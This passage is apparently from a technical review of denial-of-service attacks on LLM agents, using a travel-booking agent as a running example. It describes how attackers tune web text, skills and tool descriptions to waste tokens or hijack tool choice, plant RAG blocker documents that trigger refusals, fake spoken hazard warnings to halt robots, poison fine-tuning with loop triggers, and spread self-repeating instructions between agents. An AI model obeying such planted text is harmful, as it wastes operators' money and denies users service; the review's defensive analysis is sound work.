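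Success depended heavily on what the attacker knew about the model and the task. On Llama 3.1 70B, whose internals the researchers could inspect, both stages worked in 80% to 87% of tasks. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could reach only through its public interface, both worked in 30% to 48%. The researchers tuned each string to a single task. When they reused strings on other tasks for the same shopping agent, success fell to 31% on Llama and 19% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. This reuse test is closer to the situation of a real page author, who can't know what each visitor has asked their agent to do.

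The attack makes financial sense only if the same text reaches many agents, because tuning the text costs the attacker far more than one slow run costs the victim. Tuning one string for GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $10, and tuning the second page took another 900 trial runs.

Li, Mu and colleagues tested two defences on the Llama shopping agent, and both harmed ordinary work. One discarded content that seemed irrelevant to the task. At a setting that cut the attack's success from 87% to 48%, accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 95% to 64%. The other stopped a run if any single step was unusually long. At one setting, it reduced the attack's success to 58% but also stopped 28% of ordinary tasks. The attacks it missed still produced 9.2 times the normal reasoning, because they spread the extra work over many steps. The researchers did not test a limit on the total reasoning in a run.

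### Long reasoning within one model call

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers usually charge for this text as output even if the user never sees it. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) put decoy problems into documents that an application retrieves. The model worked on the decoys as well as the user's question, and used up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

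A contradiction may keep an agent working as effectively as a puzzle. *Inducing Overthink*, another ICML 2026 paper, reports that reasoning models produce long, redundant reasoning when their input is incomplete or logically inconsistent. A hotel listing with two different check-out times might therefore slow the travel agent even if nobody intended it to.

The maximum reply length limits how many tokens an attack can make the model produce in a single call. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, each call was capped at 16,384 output tokens, so a decoy problem produced at most about 13,000 per request. Withholding the result made the model write at length in every call, which produced several times as many tokens.

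In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a different attacker, an ordinary user of a model service. Their program tried short prompts, observed only the length of each reply, and found 20-token prompts that kept the model writing. It worked on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and the search cost less than a dollar for each. When they reused the prompts on unrelated models, most produced fewer than 800 tokens, so an attacker would need to repeat the search for each target.

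The researchers then sent ten such prompts a minute to their own server, which ran a small 8-billion-parameter model on four old consumer graphics cards. After the 80th prompt the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. The paper reports that throughput can fall to 1% of normal. The researchers measured this on private servers and sent only a few queries to commercial services. A large provider has far more capacity to absorb such prompts.

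Capping replies at 1,024 tokens made almost no difference to this server, and even a cap of 256 left it markedly slower. Only a cap of 128 kept it stable, which is too short for most uses. On a larger server, a detector of repeated phrases delayed the collapse by only a few dozen prompts. A fairer queue, which sent each request to the back after it had generated 1,024 tokens, did work, but it slowed legitimate long answers. Li, Wang and colleagues expect that several attackers acting together could still congest the queue.

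If the travel company rents its model, the provider has to manage that queue. The company pays for the long reply, but at $10 per million output tokens, a single 32,768-token reply costs only 33 cents.

### Simulated agents and a real deployment

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that users extend with "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts. Dong and Lu built a hostile skill that works on the same principle as *Beyond Max Tokens*. It requires multiple steps and long number sequences, and it returns an error if the agent abbreviates a sequence. They installed it through OpenClaw's normal installer and ran it on commercial models through the models' usual interfaces. The weakest version had two steps and sequences of 50 numbers, and the strongest had five steps and sequences of 2,000. The table compares the strongest version with a normal request.

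| Model | Input tokens normally | Input tokens under attack | Increase | Cost normally | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4× | $0.02 | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9× | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1× | $0.19 | $1.01 |

Input grew 2.7-fold to 16.4-fold across all three versions. The costs leave out caching discounts, and more than 90% of the input under attack came from the cache, so the actual bills would have been lower. At the strongest setting, where the user would have paid the most, Claude never returned the requested result. Its history filled the context, and the run failed even after the host condensed that history.

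The 16-fold and 658-fold increases differ partly because the studies counted different things from different starting points. Zhou and colleagues counted output, which began at 87 tokens for Mistral Large. Dong and Lu counted input in their main figures, and OpenClaw sends a lot of it even for a simple request: its own instructions, tool descriptions, files from the user's workspace and the instructions for every enabled skill. Their results also depend on the comparison chosen. One Gemini run used 8.9 times as many tokens as a matched normal run, about half the increase in the table.

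The agents' abilities also differed. An OpenClaw agent can run code, so DeepSeek soon wrote a short script to generate the number sequence. Gemini wrote out some of the numbers itself before doing the same. Its total output never exceeded 1,273 tokens, while every model in the simulation wrote more than 57,000 on average. Dong and Lu changed one number at each step so that the agent could not reuse an old sequence, but DeepSeek updated its script. The attack still cost money because each step made the model reread a long history. Dong and Lu's wording was also less refined, since they used a fixed design instead of searching for the best text for each model.

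The highest ratios in the simulation and on OpenClaw differ by a factor of 40, but the attacks would cost similar amounts. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, the attacked requests in the simulation would cost 57 to 90 cents for output alone. The strongest attacks on OpenClaw would cost 35 to 67 cents for input and output together, without caching.

A real deployment doesn't guarantee a small ratio, either. Qwen-Code is also a real product, and its token use rose by as much as 142 times from an already large baseline. The OpenClaw skill released its result after at most five steps, and the Gemini run with a matched comparison made only nine extra model calls. But the circle of tools had no end, and the host allowed 1,000 turns. To judge which figure applies, an operator should therefore first check how many turns its host permits.

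### How an attacker comes to control a tool

Dong and Lu list several ways for a hostile skill to reach an agent. The attacker can publish it in a public registry, where users install skills with one command, or tamper with a package that a legitimate skill depends on. Someone with access to the machine can copy the files into place. An injected instruction might lead the agent to write and install the skill itself. The researchers installed their own skill, so they didn't measure how often any of these routes would succeed.

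Checking a tool before approving it is only a partial defence. *When MCP Servers Attack* explains that a server can hide a harmful tool among several useful ones. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, adds that MCP gives clients no way to verify that a tool's description or code has not changed since they approved it. The operator of a remote tool could behave well for months and then add verification steps for selected customers.

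Hostile tools exist. Lee and colleagues cite tampered MCP packages on npm, a large public software registry. The motive for using a tool to waste tokens is less clear, because someone who controls an e-mail or payment tool could commit more profitable crimes. A competitor or an extortionist might want to disrupt the service, and a tool's operator might want more revenue. If the flight service charges one cent per search, twelve unnecessary searches earn it twelve cents, and a customer would struggle to tell this from clumsy design. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes another way to profit. A hostile server can use sampling, the MCP feature for requesting text from the user's model, to get its work done at the user's expense.

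The risk therefore depends largely on where an agent's tools come from. The travel company chose four tools from suppliers it knows, so an attacker would have to compromise a supplier or its software. A personal assistant with dozens of skills from a community registry is much more exposed. For the travel company's agent, hostile text in a hotel listing is a more likely threat than a hostile tool, because any hotel can edit its own description.

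## How an agent is led to the wrong service or made to stop

A confusion attack can deny service by changing a single decision by the agent, such as which tool to call, what to do next or whether to continue. Such an attack often uses too few calls or tokens to reach a limit.

### How a model chooses among tools

The host sends the model a list of tools with every call. The tool's operator writes each entry, which contains a name, a description in ordinary language and the parameters (inputs) the tool accepts.

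The travel agent's four tools fit easily into the context, but an agent with thousands of tools must first narrow them down. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A retriever compares texts by meaning to find the few tool descriptions closest to the request (five in most of the paper's tests), and the model chooses among those.

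Names are a poor way to tell tools apart. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) examined the listings of 367,174 MCP tools. Among those that send e-mail, 169 were named "send_email", and these used 78 different sets of parameters.

The researchers then offered five models several tools that could all do the job and differed in only one respect. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. When two tools for placing an order differed only in name, every model picked the one listed first in 92% to 100% of trials.

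Parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. When one of two e-mail tools called its address field "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models picked that tool in only 1% to 10% of trials, compared with 35% to 51% when the field was called "receiver". Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" sounds like an internal identifier, which the user hadn't supplied. A specific requirement in the request could also outweigh list order. When the user wanted to copy in a second person and only one tool allowed it, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second.

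Favourable wording also changes which tool an agent chooses. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, on pairs of tools. Adding praise that made no checkable claims raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points. When the two listings were identical, the first tool's share was about 72 points higher than the second's.

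Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numeric limit, such as a cap on recipients, was too low for the task, praise raised how often nano chose it from 16% to 51%. Praise had no such effect when the tool covered the wrong region or language.

The effect of list order varies between tests, even for the same model. In Wang's smaller exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second tool and picked the first in only 21% of trials, but it almost always picked the first in several of Li and colleagues' comparisons. An operator therefore has to measure the effect with its own instructions and tools.

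### Two hotel tools with nearly the same name

Suppose the travel agent's "hotel_search" comes from a supplier with a large inventory. An engineer installs a package of map tools from another company, and the package includes "hotels_search", which covers only a few hundred hotels. Neither company is hostile. The host can tell the tools apart because it adds the server's name to each one, but the model has to choose between two entries that look alike. If the host lists tools in the order their servers connect, a restart could change that order and move nearly all hotel searches to the tool with fewer hotels.

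A customer asks for two nights in Lisbon. The model searches twice for flights and twice for hotels, but for hotels it uses "hotels_search", which finds nothing. The agent apologises and ends the run after five model calls instead of eight, having read 30,000 tokens instead of 60,000. Without caching, the run costs 6 cents instead of 12. The table shows how this and two other results would look.

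| What "hotels_search" returns | What the user sees | What the operator sees | What the logs contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rooms | An apology, although other hotels have rooms | A completed run at half the usual cost | Valid calls to a permitted tool and successful returns |
| A few expensive rooms | A booking at a poor price | A normal booking | The usual sequence of calls, with one tool name slightly different |
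| An error | A delay, then an apology or a booking through the other tool | More errors from one supplier | Failed calls, perhaps followed by a call to "hotel_search" |

Only the error looks like a fault. If the logs record calls but not the list of available tools, the operator can't tell from them that the model had a better option. The operator would need to save that list, in the order the model received it. A sudden fall in calls to "hotel_search" or in bookings per search would be another clue.

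*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of MCP servers, treats wrong selection as an ordinary result of inadequate descriptions, with no attacker involved. Ambiguous names also cause trouble in conventional software. A duplicate waypoint name once stopped a system that processes flight plans.

The simplest remedy is to remove one of the hotel tools. If the company needs both suppliers, the host can give the model a single hotel tool and use ordinary code to select the supplier for each search.

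Where the model must choose, clearer listings help more than warnings. When Wang put capabilities and limits into separate labelled fields and removed the sales text, nano's correct choices rose from 49% to 88% in the tasks where a numeric limit mattered. In the exploratory tests, a warning in the standing instructions that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one of five models.

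### Descriptions written to win the choice

Besides praising a tool in its description, an attacker can test different descriptions until one gets the agent to choose the tool. Shi and colleagues assumed that the attacker could publish a tool but knew nothing about the victim's model, retriever, other tools or exact requests. They built a stand-in agent and used it to tune a description in two parts. One part resembled the expected requests, so that the retriever would find the tool, and the other influenced the model's choice.

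The tests covered eight models, all now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. In the version of the attack where a language model wrote the hostile tool's description, the tested models chose that tool in 78% to nearly 100% of cases. GPT-4o chose it 96.4% of the time on the MetaTool benchmark and 85.1% on ToolBench. Although ToolBench had 9,650 legitimate tools, the retriever put the single hostile one in its top five results 95% of the time.

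In a separate test on GPT-4o, the full description succeeded in 99% of cases. It succeeded in 5% without the part aimed at the model, and in 63% without the part aimed at the retriever. An attacker whose description only instructs the model will often fail because the retriever never finds the tool.

The defences did poorly against this attack. It still succeeded in 90% to 99.7% of cases against models trained with StruQ or SecAlign, two methods that teach a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. One detector, which checks whether a text distracts a model from a simple known task, missed every hostile description. Another, which looks for short stretches of improbable text, missed six of the seven descriptions on MetaTool and all seven on ToolBench. Shi and colleagues explain that the descriptions stay close to the subject of the task, so little in them looks out of place.

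*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) presents a newer attack with tool descriptions that are harder to recognise. A language model repeatedly rewrote an honest tool's description. After each round, it received examples that had been chosen or rejected, along with a measure of how natural they sounded. Tuning took about four and a half minutes per task. The descriptions were tuned on Llama 3.3 70B and then tested on four other models. GPT-5 chose the hostile tool in 92% of cases on one benchmark and 90% on another. The lowest rate for any of the four models was 74%.

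The 92% rate overstates the gain from the tuned wording, because an honest duplicate of a tool would also win some requests, about half if neither tool had an advantage. Success also depended on the number of competing tools. On one benchmark with Llama, the success rate fell from 89% to 80% when the list grew from 10 tools to 20. With three honest tools that could all meet the request, it was 76%. An attacker who published three hostile tools raised it to 95%.

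Five detectors flagged at most 4.25% of these descriptions on the main benchmark. One of them, based on a language model, had caught 85% of the descriptions made with Shi and colleagues' method, which contained more obvious appeals to the model. People did no better when they ranked six descriptions from most to least suspicious, giving the new ones an average rank of 4.00 and the honest ones 4.03. Someone checking descriptions before installation would therefore probably not catch the new ones by their wording.

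*Spoofing the Toolbox* measured only which tool the model selected. Its hostile tools did nothing, and Dai and colleagues didn't upload them to a public registry. To deny service, an attacker would still have to get a tool onto the victim's list and make it return nothing useful. *MCP-38* lists cruder ways to get a tool selected, including filling its description with hundreds of common search terms.

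### How this differs from the confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that misuses its permissions because someone with fewer permissions tricked it. In the standard example, a compiler (a program that translates code) has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to write its output there, and the compiler overwrites the file.

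The travel agent would be a confused deputy if a hotel listing led it to refund a stranger from the company's account, because the agent can issue refunds and the listing's writer can't. By contrast, when the agent sends a Lisbon query to the wrong hotel tool, it is allowed to use that tool and nobody gains any authority, but the customer doesn't get the room.

The two problems need different defences. Before a refund, the host can check whether the customer who requested it is entitled to it. The same check would approve a search with either hotel tool, and it would have nothing to examine if the agent decided not to search. One hostile tool could cause both problems by getting the agent to select it and then misusing the information or access it receives.

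### Repeated and irrelevant actions

*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, July 2024) tested attacks meant to make agents malfunction without any obviously harmful instructions. One type was an instruction to repeat the agent's previous action many times. The other was an instruction to carry out a harmless action unrelated to the task.

Most of the tests used an emulator, in which a language model simulated the tools. The 144 test cases covered more than 300 tools. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15.3% of tasks failed without an attack, 26.4% with the irrelevant-action attack and 59.4% with the repeated-action attack. The repeated-action attack raised the failure rate from 9.1% to 32.1% on GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% on Claude 2. Attacks that used odd characters, paraphrases or optimised nonsense strings had much less effect.

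The researchers also built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for analysing data files. When the command was part of the user's own request, it caused repetition in 90% of cases on the Gmail agent and 85% on the data agent. Users gain little by breaking their own sessions, so the results for text from outsiders better indicate the danger to other people. Commands hidden in incoming e-mails caused repetition in 20% of cases and the wrong action in 60%, while commands hidden in data files never worked.

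In the multi-agent tests, the attacker controlled one agent and tried to disrupt another through it. When both were Gmail agents, the attacker got the second to repeat an action in 30% of cases and to take an irrelevant action in 50%. When the data agent passed its results to a Gmail agent, the rates were 80% and 75%. The data agent had ignored every command hidden in its files, yet it could pass a command on when the attacker controlled it directly. An operator therefore can't assume another agent's messages are safe just because that agent resists injected text well.

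Asking the model to check the instructions for harm or policy violations caught every attempt to steal data but none of these attacks. Repeating an action isn't harmful in itself, so a question about harm is a poor test for it. When the researchers asked about deliberate malfunction instead, the model flagged 20% of the complete requests that contained the repetition command and none that contained the irrelevant action.

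These failure rates are for models from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests on current ones. Newer models still get caught in long loops that tools create, and in 2026 some robot-control models repeatedly acknowledged false warnings instead of doing their tasks. Neither result shows how often a current agent would obey a plain command to repeat itself.

An attacker with access to a model's training can make it give extremely long answers to certain requests. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first considered an attacker who could only supply training examples. For less than a dollar, they used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune (train further) GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which contained a very long repetition. Afterwards, the model answered requests to repeat something with 16,384 tokens, the maximum, compared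 with about 490 after training on ten clean examples. The quality of its ordinary answers did not change.

Gao and colleagues then gave the attacker full control of the training and extended the method to agents that write code, operate a computer or shop online. They trained these agents to enter an endless loop or repeat actions when a chosen trigger appeared in the input. A company that downloads a model from an unknown publisher could deploy such an agent without noticing, because ordinary test requests don't contain the trigger. The travel company rents its model from a large provider, so it would be exposed mainly if it fine-tuned that model on examples it hadn't checked.

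### Warnings that make an agent stop

Many agents should stop when they receive a credible warning, and an attacker can fake one. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a household robot that receives a camera image, a transcript of nearby sound, the conversation so far and a task. Their attacker could only add a few words to the transcript, for example by playing a recording near the robot. The words were ordinary orders to stop or reports of a hazard, and the researchers did not tune them to any model.

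They tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5 38B and Qwen3-VL 32B with seven versions of the standing instructions. The basic version treated sound as trustworthy. The other six were attempted defences, some of which required a registered voice, confirmation from the camera or several warnings within five seconds. The most sceptical version told the model to treat all sound as unreliable. The table compares the basic and most sceptical versions for the five most effective phrases. "Disrupted" includes stops, false alerts to a person, and replies that acknowledge the warning but don't advance the task.

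| Model | Stopped, sound trusted | Disrupted, sound trusted | Stopped, sound distrusted | Disrupted, sound distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 77% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70% | 70% | 2% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 45% | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 84% | 96% | 10% | 98% |

Qwen rarely stopped under the sceptical instructions, but in 88% of trials it acknowledged the warning or raised an alert instead of continuing the task. It was often unproductive even without an attack, and the attack raised its disruption rate by 31.5 percentage points. On GPT-5 Nano, nearly all the remaining disruption also occurred without an attack.

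With the sceptical instructions, each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, so the instructions aren't a solution even on Gemini, where they appeared to help. Steinberg and Gal found that the tested defences that reduced the attack's success also weakened the response to real hazards. A false warning and a real one can consist of the same words, so the model can't tell which is which from the transcript alone.

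Two different warnings stopped the agents more often than the same warning repeated. Qwen stopped in 46% of trials when one phrase appeared twice and in 90% when two different phrases appeared. For GPT-5 Nano, the figures were 69% and 97%. The researchers suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. This is usually sensible, but here every warning came from the same attacker. A rule that requires several warnings before the agent stops could therefore be easy for an attacker to satisfy.

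Removing Qwen's safety training didn't make it stop less often. The altered version stopped in 14.5% of trials across all phrases and defences, compared with 13.8% for the original, and it no longer responded to real hazards at all.

Steinberg and Gal recommend checks outside the model, such as verifying a speaker's voice before the transcript reaches it, or a separate safety system that doesn't use a language model. They did not test either. The travel agent could use a similar check for fraud warnings. If a hotel listing warns that a payment service is unsafe, the model may reasonably decline to pay. Telling it to ignore all such warnings would also make it ignore real ones. The host could instead accept fraud warnings only from the payment service itself, and check that service's status before abandoning a booking.

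### Documents that block an answer

An agent can also stop because it concludes that it has no safe or reliable answer. This matters most in retrieval-augmented generation, where a program searches a collection for relevant documents and gives them to a model along with the user's question. The travel agent does something similar when it fetches a hotel's reviews.

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that adding one "blocker document" could make a system that retrieves documents to answer questions refuse a question it had previously answered. The blocker's first part repeats the expected question, which put it among the five retrieved documents more than 97% of the time. Its second part leads the model to reply that it lacks information, or that an answer would be harmful or misleading, even though the other retrieved documents may contain the answer.

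To write the second part, the researchers started with 50 meaningless tokens and changed one position at a time. They tried 32 replacements in each round and kept whichever brought the system's reply closest to a refusal. On six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the finished documents blocked 28% to 73% of the questions that the system had answered before. These documents never appeared in the results for other questions, so a general test could easily miss them.

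To use this method, the attacker must know the question's exact wording, edit the document repeatedly and see the system's replies. The search averages 160 rounds, or about 5,000 queries, for each question it tries to block, and an operator could notice that many. Blockers made for one small model worked on another at most 19% of the time. When tested directly on larger models, with ten questions each, the method blocked three questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o. Ten questions are too few to estimate a rate, and all three models are now old.

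A simpler blocker tells the model to refuse. It worked on up to 90% of questions with some of the small models, but it depends on the model following instructions in a retrieved document. The optimised version contains no instructions, so training a model to ignore them is less likely to help, but its text is improbable enough for a filter to look for. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on an established safety benchmark tended to be easier to block. They suggest that this is partly because models score higher on the benchmark if they are reluctant to give unsafe answers, and the attack exploits that reluctance.

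Researchers have since tried to remove some of these limits. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) describes blockers built without access to the target system. The attacker tests ways of causing refusals on a substitute model and reuses the successful ones for similar questions. This relies on different models having learned similar safety behavior. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies attacks that produce evasive answers. An operator who counts refusals would miss these attacks, because the system still replies at length but avoids the question.

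A hotel with bad reviews has a reason to plant a blocker document. Many customers ask an agent whether a particular hotel's reviews are good, so the question is fairly predictable, and anyone who can post a review can add a document. If the blocker works, the agent tells the customer there isn't enough information to judge. The run takes two model calls and about 9,000 input tokens, which cost less than 2 cents. The log records a successful search that returned several reviews, including the ones that would have answered the question.

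## How overload spreads between agents and the services they share

A runaway booking harms one customer at first. The harm spreads to others through what they share with that customer, such as a hotel supplier account, a machine running the model, or the messages that agents send each other. Many agents can also overload a service by choosing it at the same moment, even if each is working normally.

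### One account with an outside service

The travel company handles 172,800 bookings a day. An ordinary booking includes two hotel searches, so the hotel supplier receives 345,600 searches a day, all from one account. If 5% of the bookings turn into forty-call runs that use all 39 tool calls for hotel searches, those runs produce about 337,000 searches. The other 95% still produce about 328,000, so the supplier's load nearly doubles.

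Suppose the supplier allows 500,000 searches a day and the company normally uses about 70% of them. On the bad day, if requests arrive evenly, the quota runs out shortly after six in the evening, and hotel search then fails for every customer until the quota resets. The supplier can't block only the runaway bookings, because every search arrives as a separate request from the same account. If the supplier sets no quota, the extra load slows its servers, and its other clients wait longer.

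### A blocking message that agents pass on

Some systems divide a task among several agents that write to each other in ordinary language. One agent's output is then another's input, so a text that makes one agent repeat itself can do the same to the next.

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an instruction that makes an agent reply with the instruction itself. The reply goes back into the agent's own input, so the agent keeps repeating it, and also to neighbouring agents, which start doing the same. The researchers count an agent as blocked if, from some point on, it gives only this reply. In principle, one infected agent can block every agent its messages reach, directly or through others.

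They tested the instruction on AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks for building groups of agents, with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now old models. For comparison, they also tested the repeat-your-last-action attack from *Breaking Agents*, with an added request to pass it on. The ranges in the table cover the four models, and the first row also covers both frameworks.

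| How the agents were connected | Blocked by CORBA | Blocked by the older attack | Turns until CORBA peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, all reading every message | 30–92% | 31–64% | 1.9 |
| Chain | 78–88% | 43–45% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Ring | 85–98% | 47–57% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Tree | 57–92% | 37–52% | 4.9–7.6 |
| Star, with one agent in the centre | 92–98% | 72–82% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Random links | 67–75% | 32–57% | 5.8–6.3 |

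CORBA blocked more agents than the older attack in every arrangement with limited connections. Its advantage was less consistent when all the agents read every message, which makes an attack's ability to spread by itself less important. In those tests, with three, five or ten agents, the older attack blocked more agents in 8 of 24 comparisons, mostly on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Monitoring did little to stop the spread. When GPT-4o monitored the conversation and rated how dangerous the messages were, it intercepted fewer than 25% of the attacks. The instruction's wording is about as predictable as normal text, so a filter for unpredictable text would miss it too.

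The paper reports the number of turns but not the tokens or money used. We can roughly estimate the cost from how a shared history grows. Suppose each agent sends a 50-token message every turn and rereads all the earlier ones. Over 100 turns, a single agent would reread 247,500 tokens of its own messages. Ten agents would send ten times as many messages, each read by ten agents, so the total would be 100 times as large. That is about 25 million tokens, or $50 at $2 per million without caching, excluding the agents' standing instructions.

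The agents in these tests talked only to each other. The travel agent would be harder to infect if its hotel service returned prices and dates in fixed fields than if the service were another agent replying in free text, because the host could reject anything outside those fields.

### Messages that an attacker alters on the way

CORBA needs only one message to start. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead studies an attacker that stays between the agents and alters the messages to one of them. The attacker is a language model that reads each message meant for the victim, adds a plausible reason to refuse the task, and revises its wording in response to how the conversation develops. It can't tamper with the other agents, their tools or the messages between them.

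The researchers counted the denial-of-service attack as successful if the group's final answer was a refusal. They tested groups of three to six GPT-4o agents on biology questions, physics questions and two sets of programming problems, again with AutoGen and Camel. The success rate ranged from 63.8% to 99.3% and exceeded 80% in 23 of the 32 combinations.

Agents arranged in a chain were the most consistently vulnerable, with attack success rates of at least 84.5%, because every later agent depends on what the victim passes on. When all the agents could talk to each other, the honest ones could object, but the attack still succeeded in 75% to 97% of cases. Forceful wording helped, but even the least persuasive version worked 71% to 82% of the time in the biology tests on two of the arrangements.

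This attacker needs much more access than the author of a web page. Encrypting and signing messages would keep out someone who controls only part of the network, so the danger is greatest when messages pass through a relay that another party runs. Like other attacks that make an agent give up, this one has little visible effect on the bill.

### Retries at several layers

A failing service often receives more traffic than a healthy one because its clients retry failed requests. Suppose an airline's reservation system is down. The flight-search supplier's software calls it three times before returning an error. The travel agent's host treats that error as temporary and calls the supplier three times, so the airline receives nine calls. If the model also tries the flight-search tool three times, the airline receives 27. Three attempts is a sensible limit at each layer, but no layer tracks the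 others' attempts.

The multiplication is almost invisible while the airline is healthy. If each call fails independently with probability f, the average number of calls per search is

(1 − f²⁷) / (1 − f)

Each flight search produces an average of 1.11 calls to the airline when one call in ten fails, 2 when half fail, 9.4 when nine in ten fail, and 27 when they all fail. A test that injects occasional random errors would therefore show little of the extra load an outage can cause. The travel company normally makes four flight searches a second, so if it kept accepting bookings during the outage, the airline could receive 108 calls a second from this one client.

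The top layer is also the least predictable. A programmer sets the number of attempts in the supplier's software and the host, but whether the agent searches again depends on the model's output. The model may change the dates or the airport each time, so the attempts don't look like repeats. Each attempt also requires another model call.

When many agents retry on the same schedule, their requests arrive together. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, saw this while testing a gateway, which is software that passes calls from many applications to several model providers. They ran 100 agents in parallel against a simulated provider. When the provider returned an error, all 100 agents waited the same fixed time and retried at once. Each wave of retries used up the provider's rate limit, and 25% of the requests failed permanently even though the original fault was brief. Retries can also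 cost money, because providers charge for any text they generated before a reply broke off.

The researchers also published a simulation in which 100 agents switch at the same moment to a backup provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. Even with a perfect queue, the last agent would wait about 6.7 minutes (100 ÷ 15) for one reply. Without a queue, the outcome depends on how many times each agent retries. If the provider accepted one request every four seconds and each waiting agent retried every second, the group would send about 20,000 requests to get 100 accepted. If each agent gave up after three attempts, nearly all would fail.

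Pandey and Singh recommend randomised backoff and a circuit breaker. Backoff would prevent most of the 20,000 requests but couldn't shorten the 6.7 minutes, because the backup is too small. An operator who relies on a backup provider therefore needs to compare that provider's limit with the full normal load, counting eight model calls for each ordinary booking.

### Faults inside a shared gateway

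A gateway can keep a failure going after the provider has recovered. Pandey and Singh describe a bug in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway that limits how many requests may be open at once. The gateway added one to a counter when a request began, but after some provider errors it never subtracted it. These uncleared counts accumulated until the counter reached its limit and the gateway refused every new request, even though none were running. The user who reported the bug had to clear the counter by hand.

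Another LiteLLM bug let one request hold up all the others. A function that fetched images from links blocked the gateway's other work while it waited for a reply. A link to an unreachable address took two minutes to time out. During that time the gateway couldn't answer the automatic checks that tested whether it was running, so the system managing the servers restarted it. A user who noticed the effect could have repeated it with one bad link at a time.

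Heavy load can also cause confusion. In the researchers' prototype, the gateway kept the histories of all conversations in one shared store. Switching to a backup provider preserved the context almost every time with five simultaneous conversations, but only about 28% of the time with 100, because conversations overwrote one another. The backup model received fragments of other people's histories, but the gateway reported every request as a success.

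### Why similar agents crowd together

Agents that never exchange a message can still overload a service if they tend to make the same choice. Suppose N agents each use a service with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance of total demand as

N · p(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 100 independent agents each use a service half the time, demand averages 50 agents at once, with a standard deviation of 5. A service that can handle 60 would be overloaded about 2% of the time. A correlation of only 0.1 between agents leaves the average at 50 but raises the standard deviation to 16.5. If demand follows a bell curve, it would then exceed 60 more than a quarter of the time.

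Mori and Johnson tested language models on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. In each round, three or four agents chose whether to use a resource with room for one or two. They knew the capacity, the number of agents and the demand in recent rounds. An agent gained a point if it used the resource when there was room or stayed away when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point.

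If four agents each flipped a coin to decide whether to try for one of two places, they would exceed the capacity in 5 of 16 cases (31.25%). Groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) exceeded it in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger ones (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%.

The comparison between model sizes is less sound than the comparison with coin-flipping, because the 43 runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how much randomness the researchers added. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences may explain part of the gap. Personality alone could have a large effect. With three agents and one place, a group told to be cautious overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, compared with 89% for a group told to be optimistic.

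The correlation argument also fits the optimists poorly. Their choices were almost uncorrelated, but each asked for the resource about 90% of the time, which is enough to overload it. An instruction that makes every agent request a resource too often can therefore do as much damage as one that makes them act together.

In a follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) found that the effect of more sophisticated agents depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents used very small models (124 to 410 million parameters) to forecast demand, and ordinary code turned each forecast into a choice. Mixing different models and letting the agents learn from results increased overload when there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, but brought it close to zero when there was room for more than about 60%. Under scarcity, the best arrangement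 was for each agent to decide by an independent coin flip weighted to match the capacity, which works only if someone knows both the capacity and the number of agents.

### Full servers beside idle ones

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, November 2026) seems to find the opposite problem. In the study, 16 agents each had one job and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A could handle six jobs a round and server B could handle two.

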